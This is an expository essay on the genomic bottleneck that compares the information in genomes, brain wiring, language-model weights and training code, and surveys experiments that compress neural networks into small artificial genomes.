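# The genomic bottleneck and what plays the role of genes in AI training

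## Genomes, brains and trained networks

The genomic bottleneck is the gap between the information a genome can hold and the much larger amount needed to list every connection in a brain. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador introduced the phrase in *A critique of pure learning* (2019). A mammal's genome is too small to hold such a list, so it must encode a shorter set of rules by which an embryo builds a brain that can then learn. Artificial neural networks, the programs behind chatbots and image recognisers, have no genome. Developers store and copy a trained network as its full set of weights, the numbers adjusted during training. People often compare these weights to the strengths of the connections between nerve cells. It is therefore unclear which part of AI training, if any, plays the role of genes.

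A spider can build a web soon after birth without being taught, as Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*. An artificial network, by contrast, usually starts from random weights and can do nothing useful until it is trained. When Shuvaev and colleagues trained one to sort images of handwritten digits into ten classes, its accuracy rose from about 10%, the level expected from random guessing, to about 98% after some twenty passes through the training images.

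### What a genome stores

The US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), in its glossary entry *Genome*, defines a genome as the entire set of DNA instructions in a cell. DNA is a long chain of four kinds of chemical unit, called nucleotides, and their order carries the information. A gene is usually a stretch of DNA whose nucleotide order specifies the make-up of one protein.

That part of the code is simple enough that Mitchell and Cheney (2024), in *The Genomic Code*, call a gene a kind of blueprint for its protein. Other stretches of DNA matter at least as much, because they control when and where cells make each protein, and how much. Certain molecules bind only to certain sequences, and this binding pattern turns genes up or down in each part of the embryo. This is how cells with the same DNA become skin in one place and nerve in another.

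Mitchell and Cheney give several reasons why it is misleading to call the genome a blueprint, as popular accounts often do. Each part of a blueprint corresponds to a part of the building, but no stretch of DNA corresponds to the left knee. A blueprint also doesn't explain how to construct the building, and it specifies the result too exactly to account for the differences between genetically identical animals raised in near-identical conditions. A recipe is a closer comparison. It tells a cook which ingredients to combine and in what order, without having to describe the chemistry and physics that then turn them into a cake. Cakes made from the same recipe also differ slightly, as genetically identical animals do.

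Mitchell and Cheney think even "recipe" is too vague to build a theory on. They prefer to compare the genome to the narrow middle layer of an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input (say, pictures of horses) into a small code and then expands the code into new pictures of the same kind. In this comparison, evolution corresponds to the compressing half and development to the expanding half. They acknowledge that the match is imperfect, because an embryo has to build its own expanding machinery as it grows from a single cell. "Recipe" is still good enough for most purposes, as long as it is understood that a genome needs a cell to carry it out.

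### Wiring before experience

A brain's nerve cells, or neurons, pass signals to one another at junctions called synapses. A synapse's strength is how much activity in the sending neuron affects the receiving one. Learning changes these strengths and can also add or remove synapses. A brain has wiring before experience if useful synapses, with roughly useful strengths, are in place before the animal has seen or done anything that could have taught it the behaviour in question. The web-spinning spider is one case, and *Complex computation from developmental priors* (2023) lists others, including newly hatched turtles that head for the sea.

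Biologists did not always accept that genes could do this. According to Hiesinger, in *Brain wiring with composite instructions*, the prevailing view in the 1930s and 1940s was that the precision of brain wiring came mostly from learning. The neuroscientist Roger Sperry overturned that view by operating on fishes and amphibians. He rotated the animal's eye, and in some cases also cut the optic nerve and let it grow back. The animals then had inverted vision indefinitely, and no amount of experience or training corrected it, according to *Roger Sperry, the maverick brain scientist who was haunted by psyche*. If experience wired the brain, it should have corrected the error. Sperry concluded that neurons acquire chemical tags early in development and form lasting connections only with partners whose tags match.

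Recent data fit the broad idea. *A data-driven framework linking the connectome to spatial gene expression gradients* (2026) compared a map of connections in the mouse brain with maps of which genes are active where, and found gradients of gene activity that capture major features of the wiring. There is less support for the idea that each connection has its own tag. Hiesinger gives the example of netrin, a protein that textbooks describe as attracting nerve fibres towards a target in the spinal cord. More than twenty years after its discovery, experimenters found that removing netrin only at the target had little effect, while removing it along the route made the fibres go astray. Hiesinger concludes that many molecules, each with a fairly unremarkable function, together make up an instruction that none of them carries alone.

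Rules of this sort can be very short and still produce a great deal of wiring. For example, "connect to your four nearest neighbours" yields a grid of any size. Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge that the simple rules in the literature account well for repeating modules in the retina or visual cortex, but don't explain how specialised knowledge such as web-building gets into a nervous system. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) describes development as "uncompressing" the wiring diagram from general rules. That description is fair, but it doesn't specify what the rules are.

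Researchers knew of the mismatch long before it was named. Shuvaev and colleagues call it "long recognized" and cite Sperry (1963), in *Chemoaffinity in the Orderly Growth of Nerve Fiber Patterns and Connections*, among others. In a 1951 passage quoted by Ceruti and Damiano (2018) in *Plural Embodiment(s) of Mind*, the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch argued that with so many neurons, "we can inherit only the general scheme of the structure of our brains." *The Human Connectome* (2005) noted that a neuron-by-neuron map of the human brain would be several orders of magnitude larger than the genome.

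McCulloch and Zador drew very different conclusions from the same gap. McCulloch reasoned that if genes can't specify the connections, then chance and learning must supply most of them. Zador reasons that animals do so much so soon after birth that a lot of structure must be inborn, and that the genome must therefore hold it in compressed form. The gap is compatible with both conclusions, because it rules out only an inherited list of connections. Only observation can settle how much of a brain's organisation comes from inherited rules.

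### How engineers make a language model

A language model, the kind of network behind a chatbot, begins as code that engineers write. The code specifies the architecture, which is the network's layers, their sizes and how they connect. It also specifies the learning rule, the procedure that changes the weights in response to data. Finally, it contains hyperparameters, settings that engineers choose before training, such as the number of layers or the size of each learning step.

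The code does not contain the values of the weights. There are far too many to write by hand, and their number grows much faster than the code does. Zador notes that a simple network in which every unit connects to every other needs about N² weights for N units. An engineer can therefore double the units and quadruple the weights by changing one number in a file. A random-number generator sets the initial weights, and the new model's output is gibberish.

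Pretraining comes next. The model receives a stretch of text from an enormous collection and assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, to every possible next word-fragment). A loss function then scores the error, usually as the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that in fact came next. Suppose the text runs "the spider spun a web". If the model gave "web" a probability of 0.02, the loss is about 3.9; at 0.9 it would be about 0.1. The usual learning rule, gradient descent, works out for each weight whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and then nudges the weight in the direction that lowers it:

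new weight = old weight − η × (slope of the loss with respect to that weight)

Here η is the learning rate, a hyperparameter that Shuvaev and colleagues set to 0.05 for one of their image networks. After a vast number of these small updates, the model predicts text well and has learned grammar, facts and much about how people argue, flatter and console one another.

A pretrained model continues text, which is different from answering questions helpfully, so developers train it further. In fine-tuning, they usually keep the same learning rule but use a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as good answers to users' requests. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a reward function scores them, and the learning rule makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A reward function can be very short. Shuvaev and colleagues describe one that gives a simulated running creature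 points for speed and subtracts points for force. For a language model, the score might come from whether code passes its tests, or from a second network trained to predict which answers people prefer.

Each of these stages starts from the weights the previous one produced, so the meaning of "initial weights" depends on the stage. For pretraining they are random numbers, and for fine-tuning they are the weights that pretraining produced.

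### Biases, priors and loops

Even a network with random weights has an inductive bias, which is a tendency to learn some patterns rather than others that fit the data equally well. Any finite set of data fits many patterns. Zador gives the example of the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8. A learner biased towards straight lines will predict 10, while one free to use a curve with five adjustable coefficients can pass through all four points and predict 42. Every learner must have some inductive bias, because the no-free-lunch theorem rules out a learning method that does well on every possible problem. Engineers can build in a bias through the architecture. For example, convolutional networks, which are designed for images, apply the same small set of weights at every position in a picture, which is useful because an object can appear anywhere in it.

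A value prior is a tendency, present before the relevant experience, to end up with some values rather than others. A rat that avoids the smell of fox urine without ever having met a fox has a very simple value prior. Whether something as abstract as caring about honesty could also be built in is a much harder question. Whether a tendency counts as a prior depends on which experience is relevant. A pretrained model may lean towards politeness before fine-tuning begins, and that is a prior relative to fine-tuning, even though the model learned it from text.

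Animals get their inborn tendencies from evolution. Zador describes evolution as an outer loop that shapes the learner over generations, around an inner loop in which each individual learns during its life. In a fruit-eating animal, for instance, the outer loop may produce a tendency to look for trees, and each individual then learns where the local fruit groves are. Engineers who compare learning rates over many training runs are likewise running an outer loop around the inner loop of gradient descent.

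In biology, what an animal learns can affect how many offspring it has, but it does not rewrite the genes they inherit. Midler and Vazquez (2026), in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, simulated this restriction. They treated a network's starting weights as its inheritance, trained each network briefly, and then selected the best performers. The next generation received the winners' weights from before training, with some random noise added. On a task of matching items to their attributes, 4,000 generations of this left the networks no better at the task before training. However, they needed only 148 passes of ordinary training to master it, against 1,597 for networks without the evolutionary history. The journal's editors rated the evidence incomplete, and the tasks are small, but the result is an example of an outer loop improving a learner's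 ability to learn without giving it the skill itself. The simulated inheritance was also as large as the network, so it had no bottleneck.

### Genes or synapses?

If genes are a short recipe and synapses are the long result, are trained weights more like genes or more like synapses?

The weights of a trained network have an obvious resemblance to synapses. They sit on the connections between units, there are enormous numbers of them, and a learning rule adjusts them in response to data. They would also take a lot of space to write out, though a short description can be enough to produce them. One of Zador's examples of a simple rule that could specify a large network is to find the network that plays the board game Go as well as possible, given the rules of the game. That rule describes a training program in one line.

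But weights also behave like an inheritance. Every copy of a chatbot starts with the same weights, which usually stay fixed while it talks to users, and developers often begin the next round of training from them. Zador notes that in transfer learning, where a network trained on one task is the starting point for a new one, engineers typically pass on all or much of the connection matrix, whereas animals must pass everything through the genome. Zador also suggests that "supervised evolution" would be about as accurate a name as "supervised learning" for training networks on labelled examples, because a network that starts from random weights has to get from its training data both what an animal inherits and what it learns. On that view, the weights hold the equivalent of both, and the architecture, the learning rule, the reward function and the training code as a whole are rival candidates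 for the role of genes.

If trained weights are like synapses, an AI gets its values from the data and rewards in training, much as a person gets values from an upbringing. If the weights are more like genes, the values in a pretrained model are closer to an inborn temperament, which every copy starts with and which later training has to build on or counteract.

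## Counting the bits in genomes, brains, code and weights

Size, usually measured in bits, is one clue to whether trained weights are more like genes or synapses. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, and eight bits make a byte. A DNA letter is one of four nucleotides, so two such questions can identify it, and it carries at most two bits.

### The sum for a human brain

A human genome has about 3 × 10⁹ letters, so its capacity is

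3 × 10⁹ × 2 = 6 × 10⁹ bits, or 0.75 gigabytes.

Zador rounds this up to 1 GB, about an hour of streaming video.

For the brain, Zador assumes 10¹¹ neurons with about 10³ synapses each, which makes 10¹⁴ synapses. The most direct way to record the wiring is to go through the neurons one by one and write down which others each connects to. A yes-or-no question can halve the number of candidates, so picking one target out of 10¹¹ takes log₂(10¹¹), or about 37, questions. The whole list therefore needs

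10¹⁴ × 37 = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, or about 460 terabytes.

That is about 620,000 times the capacity of the genome. Zador rounds this up slightly, describing the genome as at least six orders of magnitude, or a million times, too small.

The list records which neurons connect, but not how strongly. Zador estimates that strengths would add a few bits per synapse, and doubts that brains set them very precisely, since synapses are noisy. The list also stores the order of each neuron's targets, which carries no information. Leaving out the order would shrink the list from 37 bits per synapse to about 28. Neither adjustment matters, because the gap is so large.

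Small nervous systems have no such gap. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, about 7,000 synapses and a genome of about 10⁸ letters, or 2 × 10⁸ bits. Shuvaev and colleagues calculate that a table with one yes-or-no entry for every pair of neurons would take 302², or about 9 × 10⁴, bits. The worm's genome could hold more than 2,000 copies of that table. Zador adds that the wiring is largely the same in every worm of an inbred strain, as one would expect if the genome fixed each connection. A human-sized genome that only listed connections, at a thousand per neuron, could cover only about 330,000 neurons.

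### Why published ratios differ

Other authors get different ratios, mostly because they count different things. In the slides for his talk *Brain evolution as a machine learning algorithm*, Alexei Koulakov, a co-author of Shuvaev's, counts only the cortex, the brain's folded outer sheet. He gives it fewer neurons than Zador gives the whole brain but ten times as many synapses per neuron. Shuvaev and colleagues also use the cortex, but round both numbers in the ratio to powers of ten. *Scaling in Colloidal and Biological Networks* compares the number of connections with the number of base pairs (the paired letters of double-stranded DNA) without converting either into bits. *Constructive connectomics* gives a figure for the mouse.

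| Source | What it counts | Wiring | Genome | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zador | whole human brain | 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits | 6 × 10⁹ bits | 620,000 |
| Koulakov | human cortex | 400 TB | 1 GB | 400,000 |
| Shuvaev and colleagues | human cortex | at least 10¹⁵ bits | about 10⁹ bits | 100,000 to 1 million |
| *Scaling in Colloidal and Biological Networks* | human cortex, in connections and base pairs | over 10¹⁴ | 3 × 10⁹ | over 33,000 |
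| *Constructive connectomics* | mouse brain | 10 TB | about 0.75 GB, if average for a mammal | about 13,000 |

Some people also start from the wrong size for the genome. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel speaks of "three gigabytes of DNA" in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, his interview with the AI researcher. A text file of the genome takes up three gigabytes because it uses a whole byte for each letter, but each letter carries only two bits. A person has two copies of the genome, one from each parent, which together would fill 1.5 GB at two bits per letter. But the copies are nearly identical, so the second adds little information.

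The size of the gap depends on the method, but no reasonable method closes it. Even the smallest ratio in the table is above 10,000.

### What the gap rules out

Naming a connection's target takes 37 bits if the target can be any neuron in the brain. Restricting the choice doesn't help much by itself. If each neuron could connect only to the 10,000 nearest to it, naming a target would still take about 13 bits, and the list of connections would still be more than 200,000 times too long to fit in the genome.

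The largest reduction in bits comes from using one instruction for many neurons. Suppose the brain's neurons came in 5,000 types, and the genome specified how readily each type connects to each other type. At eight bits per pair of types, that would take 5,000² × 8 = 2 × 10⁸ bits, or 25 megabytes. This is about a thirtieth of the genome's capacity, yet it would influence every synapse in the brain. A genome can therefore shape much of the brain's wiring without specifying individual connections.

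A genome can't specify every possible wiring diagram. With 6 × 10⁹ bits, there are at most 2 to the power 6 × 10⁹ different genomes, and therefore at most that many inherited plans. There are around 2 to the power 3.7 × 10¹⁵ possible lists of connections. Almost all conceivable wiring diagrams are therefore out of reach of any genome, but this is no handicap if those within reach include good ones.

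The two kinds of diagram differ in description length, the number of bits in the shortest known recipe that reproduces an object. The first billion digits of pi take up about 415 megabytes written out, but a very short program can print them all, so their description length is tiny. A billion rolls of a ten-sided die take up the same space, but no recipe for them is shorter than the list itself. The definition uses the shortest known recipe because no general method can find the shortest possible one.

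*Comments and General Discussion on “The Anatomical Problem Posed by Brain Complexity and Size”* cites the mathematician Gregory Chaitin to argue that an object can't be more complex than the program and data that build it. Some researchers expect to need zettabytes of data (a zettabyte is a trillion gigabytes) to understand the brain, but an embryo starts with about one gigabyte of genetic information. By this argument, most of those zettabytes must be redundant.

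Hiesinger appears to believe the opposite. In an interview for TechTalks' *What AI researchers can learn from the self-assembling brain* (2021), he criticises AI researchers who conclude that 1 GB is far too little and so everything must be learned. He replies that a growth process can produce "much much more information" from the same gigabyte. The article illustrates this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either live or dead. At each step, a live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, a dead cell comes to life if it has exactly three, and all other cells die or stay dead. These rules can generate extremely complicated patterns. Another example is Rule 110, in which a row of cells changes according to a rule that fits in eight bits.

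Much of this disagreement is about what "information" means. Growth can turn a gigabyte into a structure that would take terabytes to write out, which refutes the argument Hiesinger is attacking. But running a fixed program does not increase description length. If growth worked like the Game of Life, with nothing added along the way, the finished brain would still have a description about as short as the genome. The Game of Life can carry out any computation, but only from a suitable starting pattern, which then contains the information about which computation to do.

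Chaitin's limit applies to a program and its data together. For a brain, the data include everything the animal experiences and the random jostling of molecules in its cells, so an adult brain may have a much greater description length than its genome. The argument for redundancy is stronger for the wiring an animal has before experience, though chance contributes some of that detail too.

According to Princeton University Press's summary of his book *The Self-Assembling Brain*, Hiesinger also argues that the information in a network has to unfold through a process that takes time and energy, with no shortcuts. Each step of growth activates genes whose products affect which genes are active next, so reading the genome would not reveal the result. A short recipe can take a great deal of time and energy to carry out, which is also true of training a language model.

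### Many wirings will do

Evolution only has to produce a brain that works, not the one particular brain assumed in the sums so far. If half of all possible wirings worked equally well, specifying a working one would take one bit, and if one in a million did, it would take 20 bits. In general, the number of bits needed is −log₂ of the fraction of wirings that work. Nobody knows that fraction for a brain, but it must be much larger than one in 2 to the power 3.7 × 10¹⁵, since genetically identical animals grow up with different wiring and still function well.

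*Constructive connectomics* argues that its own 10 TB figure for the mouse overestimates the information needed to specify the real brain, because treating the brain as an arbitrary table of connections allows for too many possible brains. It also proposes a way for an embryo to save information. As cells divide, closely related cells tend to stay near each other and have similar genes active, which leaves smooth gradients of gene activity across the brain. Growing nerve fibres could follow these gradients. Since the embryo has to divide its cells anyway, it would get a system of addresses for long-range connections without needing a separate map.

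Like a recipe, the genome can also leave a lot to physics. Mitchell and Cheney note that it only has to set conditions under which folding proteins, stretching membranes and sticking cells reliably produce an animal within the viable range. The genome's description length can be short because the egg cell already supplies proteins that read the DNA, in a particular starting arrangement. One could count these as extra inherited information, although Mitchell and Cheney point out that the previous generation's DNA directed their production.

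Mitchell and Cheney call the genome a generative model, a compressed code like an autoencoder's. Animal breeders regularly shift one trait while leaving the average of the others unchanged, although most traits depend on a great many genetic variants and most variants affect several traits. Mitchell and Cheney compare this to networks that generate pictures of faces, in which engineers can change a face's age or facial hair separately, even though no single number in the code stands for either. If they are right, the small size of the genome does not stop selection from adjusting one inborn tendency on its own.

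### How much of the genome is in use

The figure of 6 × 10⁹ bits is an upper limit, and evolution has probably put much less information into the genome. Researchers have detected the effects of natural selection on less than 15% of human DNA, according to *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution* (Hledík, Barton and Tkačik, 2022). Fifteen per cent of the upper limit is 9 × 10⁸ bits, or about 110 megabytes, which raises Zador's ratio from 620,000 to about 4 million. Even that DNA probably carries less than two bits per letter, because different sequences can often have the same effect, and it has to specify the liver and the skeleton as well as the brain.

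However, Hledík and colleagues argue that DNA with no detectable selection could still hold a considerable amount of information in total if selection favours very many letters very slightly. The 15% is therefore a rough guide rather than a second upper limit.

Genome size also varies widely between species. Zador notes that the human genome is about average for a mammal, while the marbled lungfish's is more than 40 times as large. He takes this as a sign that the human genome could have been much bigger, and that its small size might be useful because a short code forces evolution to find general wiring rules. The lungfish is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because even its genome could hold only about one part in 15,000 of the list for a human brain. A longer genome also isn't necessarily more informative, since repeating a sequence a thousand times adds almost nothing to description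 length. Evolution would need time to fill the extra space with useful information.

### How fast selection adds information

The geneticist Motoo Kimura estimated how much time. Kimura (1960), in *Genetic load of a population and its significance in evolution*, starts from the reproduction that a population loses in each generation while fitter gene variants replace older ones. He calls this the substitutional load, L, and calculates the information gained as

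H = L / ln 2 ≈ 1.44 × L bits per generation.

*Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* explains the reasoning more simply. If two parents have 16 children and only two of them reproduce, selection has cut the possibilities to an eighth, which is three halvings, or three bits. Kimura's value for L was 0.199, equivalent to losing about 18% of reproduction per generation, which gives 0.29 bits. At that rate, he estimated, animals have gained about 10⁸ bits (12.5 megabytes) in the 500 million years since the Cambrian began. Kimura concluded in *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution* (1961) that this information must account for all the improvement in organisation of higher animals over their Cambrian ancestors.

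Later authors disagreed about whether the limit was so low. *Speed Limit and Complexity Bound For Evolution (post summary)* reports that a 1995 calculation by R. P. Worden also allowed only about one bit per generation. It also reports that a computer simulation contradicted the 25-megabyte ceiling that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had tried to derive for the human genome. *On Non-Random Mating, Adaptive Evolution, and Information Theory* describes a model by the physicist David MacKay in which an asexual population gains at most about one bit per generation through selection, while one with sexual recombination can gain on the order of √G bits, where G is the size of the genome. This result depends on each gene adding to fitness independently, and real genes often interact.

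Hledík and colleagues explain why the early limits were too strict. They measure information by how far selection changes the likely outcome of evolution compared with chance alone. If selection fixes *n* DNA letters exactly and leaves the rest to chance, for example, it has put 2*n* bits into the genome. They then prove that the average gain per generation can't exceed

k × N × C,

where N is the number of individuals, C is a measure of how unequal their reproductive prospects are, and k is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 when selection acts on both parents. Kimura's limit has no N in it. He and Worden assumed that selection pushes a variant through the population with no element of luck, which is the most expensive way to do it. In the extreme case, only the carriers of a variant are allowed to breed, and selection gets one bit for each unit of C. When a variant has only a slight advantage,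 selection can get up to N bits for the same cost.

Hledík and colleagues simulated how information can build up from slight advantages. Their population had 40 individuals, with 1,000 places in the genome that each had a better and a worse version. Selection made the better version only somewhat more common at each place, which amounted to 0.088 bits per place and about 88 bits in total. The population maintained this information with very small differences in fitness.

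For a population of 10,000 with modest differences in fitness, the new bound is 2 × 10,000 × 0.03 = 600 bits per generation, or 6 × 10⁸ bits in a million generations. That is a tenth of the human genome's capacity. Hledík and colleagues think human ancestors are unlikely to have gained information this quickly, because some selection was strong and therefore wasteful, and changing conditions would have reversed some of the gains.

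Even at 600 bits per generation, selection would need about 6 × 10¹² generations to write Zador's list of connections into a genome. At one generation a year, there have been about 5 × 10⁸ since the Cambrian began. The bound rises with population size, so this does not prove that selection could never have done it. But it suggests that more DNA wouldn't have removed the bottleneck, because evolution would still have lacked the time to select for each of 10¹⁴ connections separately.

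### The same sums for a training run

Training a language model also moves information from a very large source into a smaller store. The source is text, which developers divide into word-fragments called tokens. In the interview with Karpathy, Patel uses the example of Llama 3 70B, a model from Meta with 70 billion weights that trained on 15 trillion tokens. He gives the storage in the weights as 0.07 bits per token. Assuming 16 bits for each weight, this is easy to check:

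70 × 10⁹ × 16 = 1.12 × 10¹² bits, or 140 gigabytes

1.12 × 10¹² / (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 0.075 bits per token.

The result depends heavily on the model size the engineers chose. The 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3 trained on the same amount of text and has only 0.009 bits of storage per token. A model with a trillion weights would have slightly more than one bit per token.

Patel contrasts the 0.07 bits with the temporary memory that the model builds up while reading a prompt, which takes 320 kilobytes per token, about 35 million times as much. This storage far exceeds the information in the tokens, since Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens and 17 bits are enough to identify any one of them. Like a brain's repeating modules, this memory is much larger than its recipe. The model calculates it from the tokens and its own weights, and could do so again at any time.

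At 17 bits per token, the training text is about 2.6 × 10¹⁴ bits, or 32 terabytes. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, put it at around 7 terabytes. That is less than four bits per token, which might be right for very well compressed text but is too low for ordinary files. By either figure, the text is at least 50 times the size of the 70-billion-weight model, so the weights can't contain a full copy of it.

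### How much a weight can hold

A weight that takes up 16 bits on disk doesn't necessarily hold 16 bits of anything learned. Morris and colleagues measured how much it does hold by training models on random sequences. Random data contain no patterns, so a model can only do better than guessing by memorising. The experimenters then used the model to compress the data. The cost of encoding a token is the same negative logarithm that serves as the loss in pretraining, taken to base 2 so that it comes out in bits. The amount memorised is the size of the data without the model, minus the size with it:

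bits memorised = bits to encode the data without the model − bits to encode it with the model.

Morris and colleagues trained each model on larger and larger datasets until this number stopped rising, and took the plateau as the model's capacity. Capacity averaged 3.51 bits per weight for weights stored in 16 bits and 3.83 for weights stored in 32, so doubling the storage increased capacity by only 9%. On real text, the models memorised until they reached capacity, then increasingly replaced memorised details with general patterns.

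*Physics of Language Models* (2024) measured knowledge of facts instead of random strings and found a capacity of about 2 bits per weight, provided the model saw each fact 1,000 times in training. Reducing each weight to 8 bits did not lower this capacity, but reducing it to 4 bits lowered the capacity to 0.7 bits per weight. The paper estimates that a model with 7 billion weights could hold 14 billion bits, more than English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) combines these results into a range of 2 to 4 bits per weight.

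Measurements like these depend on how long the training lasts and what counts as memorised. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) tested adapters, small sets of extra weights that developers train while leaving the original model unchanged. An adapter for a model with 1.5 billion weights stored 2.00 bits per adapter weight, and might have stored more with longer training. An adapter for a smaller model scored zero on the largest dataset, although it had learned something, since training had reduced the number of bits needed to encode new random sequences from 1,068 to about 840. The test counts nothing as memorised until a training sequence can be encoded in fewer than 704 bits.

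Morris and colleagues use a round figure of 3.6 bits per weight. At that rate, Llama 3 70B could hold about 2.5 × 10¹¹ bits, or 32 gigabytes, though this is an extrapolation because their largest models had 1.5 billion weights. Using this capacity estimate would reduce Patel's 0.07 bits per token to about 0.02.

### Where the bits in the weights come from

Morris and colleagues describe a trained model as the output of a training algorithm applied to a dataset. The algorithm includes the code and its hyperparameters, and it needs a random seed, a short number that a random-number generator uses to set the initial weights and the order of the text. Anyone with the code, seed and data can rerun the training and get the same weights, provided that engineers also fix the order in which parallel chips add numbers. Otherwise, the chips may round differently on each run.

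The seed adds almost no bits. Before training, the random weights of a 70-billion-weight model fill 140 gigabytes, and no ordinary compression program could shrink them much. Their description length is still tiny, because a few lines of code and the seed can reproduce them. After training, the file is the same size, but reproducing it also requires the training data.

The code can't account for much of what the weights hold either. A teaching program that trains a small language model can fit into a few hundred lines, or perhaps 30 kilobytes. If the code for a large model were 10 megabytes, it would be 0.03% of the 32 gigabytes that the weights of Llama 3 70B could hold. Even if those weights were only a tenth full, the code could have supplied at most 0.3% of their contents, and the rest must have come from the training text.

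This is true of language models but not of every neural network. A program can learn Go by playing against itself, without any human games. The code then generates all the data, so the code, the seed and the rules of the game are a complete recipe for the trained weights, whereas the recipe for a language model must also include its training text. Even if the Go program's weights fill many gigabytes, their description length is no more than that of the recipe. Such a network is closer to Hiesinger's picture of growth, in which a short recipe and a lot of computation produce a large structure.

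Bit counts also don't measure importance. A very short reward function can determine whether a model learns to flatter its users or correct them, and a small part of the genome could similarly have a large effect on what an animal wants. The counts show where most of the information comes from, but the values may come from somewhere else.

### Comparing the two ratios

The ratio of weights to code in a training run can be almost anything, depending on what counts as code and how large the model is. A match with the ratio of synapses to genome is therefore not evidence that code is the genome of an AI. The weights of Llama 3 70B are 14,000 times the size of a 10-megabyte code base. If only the core 30 kilobytes count as code, the ratio is nearly 5 million. If the code includes a gigabyte of the software libraries it uses, the ratio drops to 140. A program of about 225 kilobytes would reproduce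 Zador's 620,000. The 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3 can use essentially the same code as the larger one, with a few numbers changed, but its ratio is about one-ninth as large.

The biological ratio varies nearly as much, depending on how the genome's information is counted. It is 620,000 using the genome's full capacity, about 4 million using only the part under detectable selection, and 37 million using Kimura's estimate of the information selection has added since the Cambrian.

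The two ratios also measure different properties of a network. Zador's 37 bits per synapse specify only which neuron connects to which, not how strongly. A language model's architecture already fixes which units connect, so the bits in its weights specify only the strength of the connections. Counting only connection strength in a brain, at 4 bits for each of 10¹⁴ synapses, would give a ratio of about 67,000.

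A fairer comparison would use description length on both sides, meaning the number of bits needed to specify a network that works as well as the real one. No such figure exists for a newborn animal's brain, because nobody can yet rewire a brain according to a shorter recipe and see whether the animal still behaves normally. Researchers can run this test on an artificial network by rebuilding it from a shorter description and measuring how well it performs.

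## Experiments that squeeze a network through a small artificial genome

Shuvaev and colleagues ran this test by giving an artificial network a genome, in the form of a second, much smaller network called the g-network (for "genomic"). The g-network produces the weights of the larger network, called the p-network after "phenotype", the biologist's word for the organism that grows from a genome. If the p-network performs well with these weights before any training of its own, it has something like an inborn skill, and the g-network is a short description of that skill.

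### How the g-network works

Every neuron in the p-network has a label, a string of zeros and ones. Each digit stands for the presence or absence of a molecular tag on the neuron, much like the tags Sperry proposed. The g-network takes the labels of two neurons and outputs the weight between them, and repeating this for every pair fills in the whole p-network. In their 2021 preprint, Shuvaev and colleagues suggest that one digit could distinguish neurons that excite their targets from neurons that inhibit them. They do not present the g-network as a realistic model of development.

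The network for handwritten digits has 784 input neurons (one per pixel), 800 hidden neurons and 10 outputs. Each pixel's label has five binary digits for its column and five for its row. These follow the Gray code, a way of counting in binary in which consecutive numbers differ in only one digit. Neighbouring pixels therefore have similar labels, which makes it easy for the g-network to give them similar weights. The hidden neurons are numbered from 1 to 800.

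The aim is to find a genome G that minimises

J = E₀(G) + λ × H(G),

where E₀ is the p-network's error before any training, H is the size of the genome in bits, and λ sets how much extra error is acceptable for a smaller genome. In practice, Shuvaev and colleagues counted the g-network's weights instead of its bits, fixed that number in advance, and minimised the error for that size.

The two networks train in alternation. The p-network starts with random weights and trains on 10,000 images. The g-network then trains to reproduce the resulting weights from the labels. It is far too small to memorise every weight, so it can only approximate them. These approximations replace the p-network's weights, and the next round starts from there. After 500 rounds, the p-network's weights solve the task, and the g-network can reproduce them with little loss.

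This procedure failed at first on a network with nine layers. An untrained g-network produced such poor weights that the p-network output only zeros and could not learn. Shuvaev and colleagues solved this by mixing the weights the g-network produced with the p-network's own weights from the previous round. The previous round's weights made up a fraction e^(−n/20) of the mix in round n, which is 37% in round 20 and less than 1% by round 100.

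### Why the genome can stay small

Giving each of N neurons a unique label takes at least log₂ N binary digits, which is 10 digits for 800 neurons and 37 for the 10¹¹ neurons of a human brain. If the hidden layer were doubled to 1,600 neurons, the p-network would grow from about 636,000 weights to 1.27 million. Each hidden neuron's label would need only one more digit, which would add 65 numbers to a genome of about 2,000.

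The minimum size of the genome therefore grows with log N, while the number of possible connections grows with N². This scaling holds only if the genome does not have to store the labels. A computer can generate them by counting, but an embryo would have to produce them as it grows, perhaps through the gradients of gene activity described earlier. A genome of the minimum size is large enough to distinguish every neuron, but it may be too small to hold a useful wiring rule.

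### Skill before training

The table shows results for MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour pictures in ten categories, such as airplanes, cars and cats. Guessing would score 10% on either.

| Images | Numbers in the genome | Compression | Accuracy before training | Accuracy of an ordinary trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,973 | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
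| MNIST | 613 | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 14,958 | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |
| CIFAR-10 | 9,378 | 146-fold | 72% | 89% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,798 | 361-fold | 56% | 89% |

As a control, Shuvaev and colleagues shuffled the generated weights of the MNIST network. Accuracy fell to 10%, so the network's skill depended on where each weight went, not just on the overall distribution of values. The shuffled network still learned much faster than one with ordinary random weights. Compression also changed what the network responded to. The compressed network's weights looked like detectors for stripes and edges, while an ordinary network's looked more like templates for particular digits.

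The network for CIFAR-10 could not be compressed as much. The images are harder to classify, and the network is convolutional, so it probably has less repetition left to remove.

The method also worked on networks that play video games. On BeamRider, in which the player shoots enemy ships, a network with 3.3 million weights kept nearly all of its performance when compressed up to about 3,500-fold, to a genome of fewer than 1,000 numbers. Results for Space Invaders were similar. However, ordinary training only doubled the score on BeamRider, so there was little learned skill for the genome to preserve.

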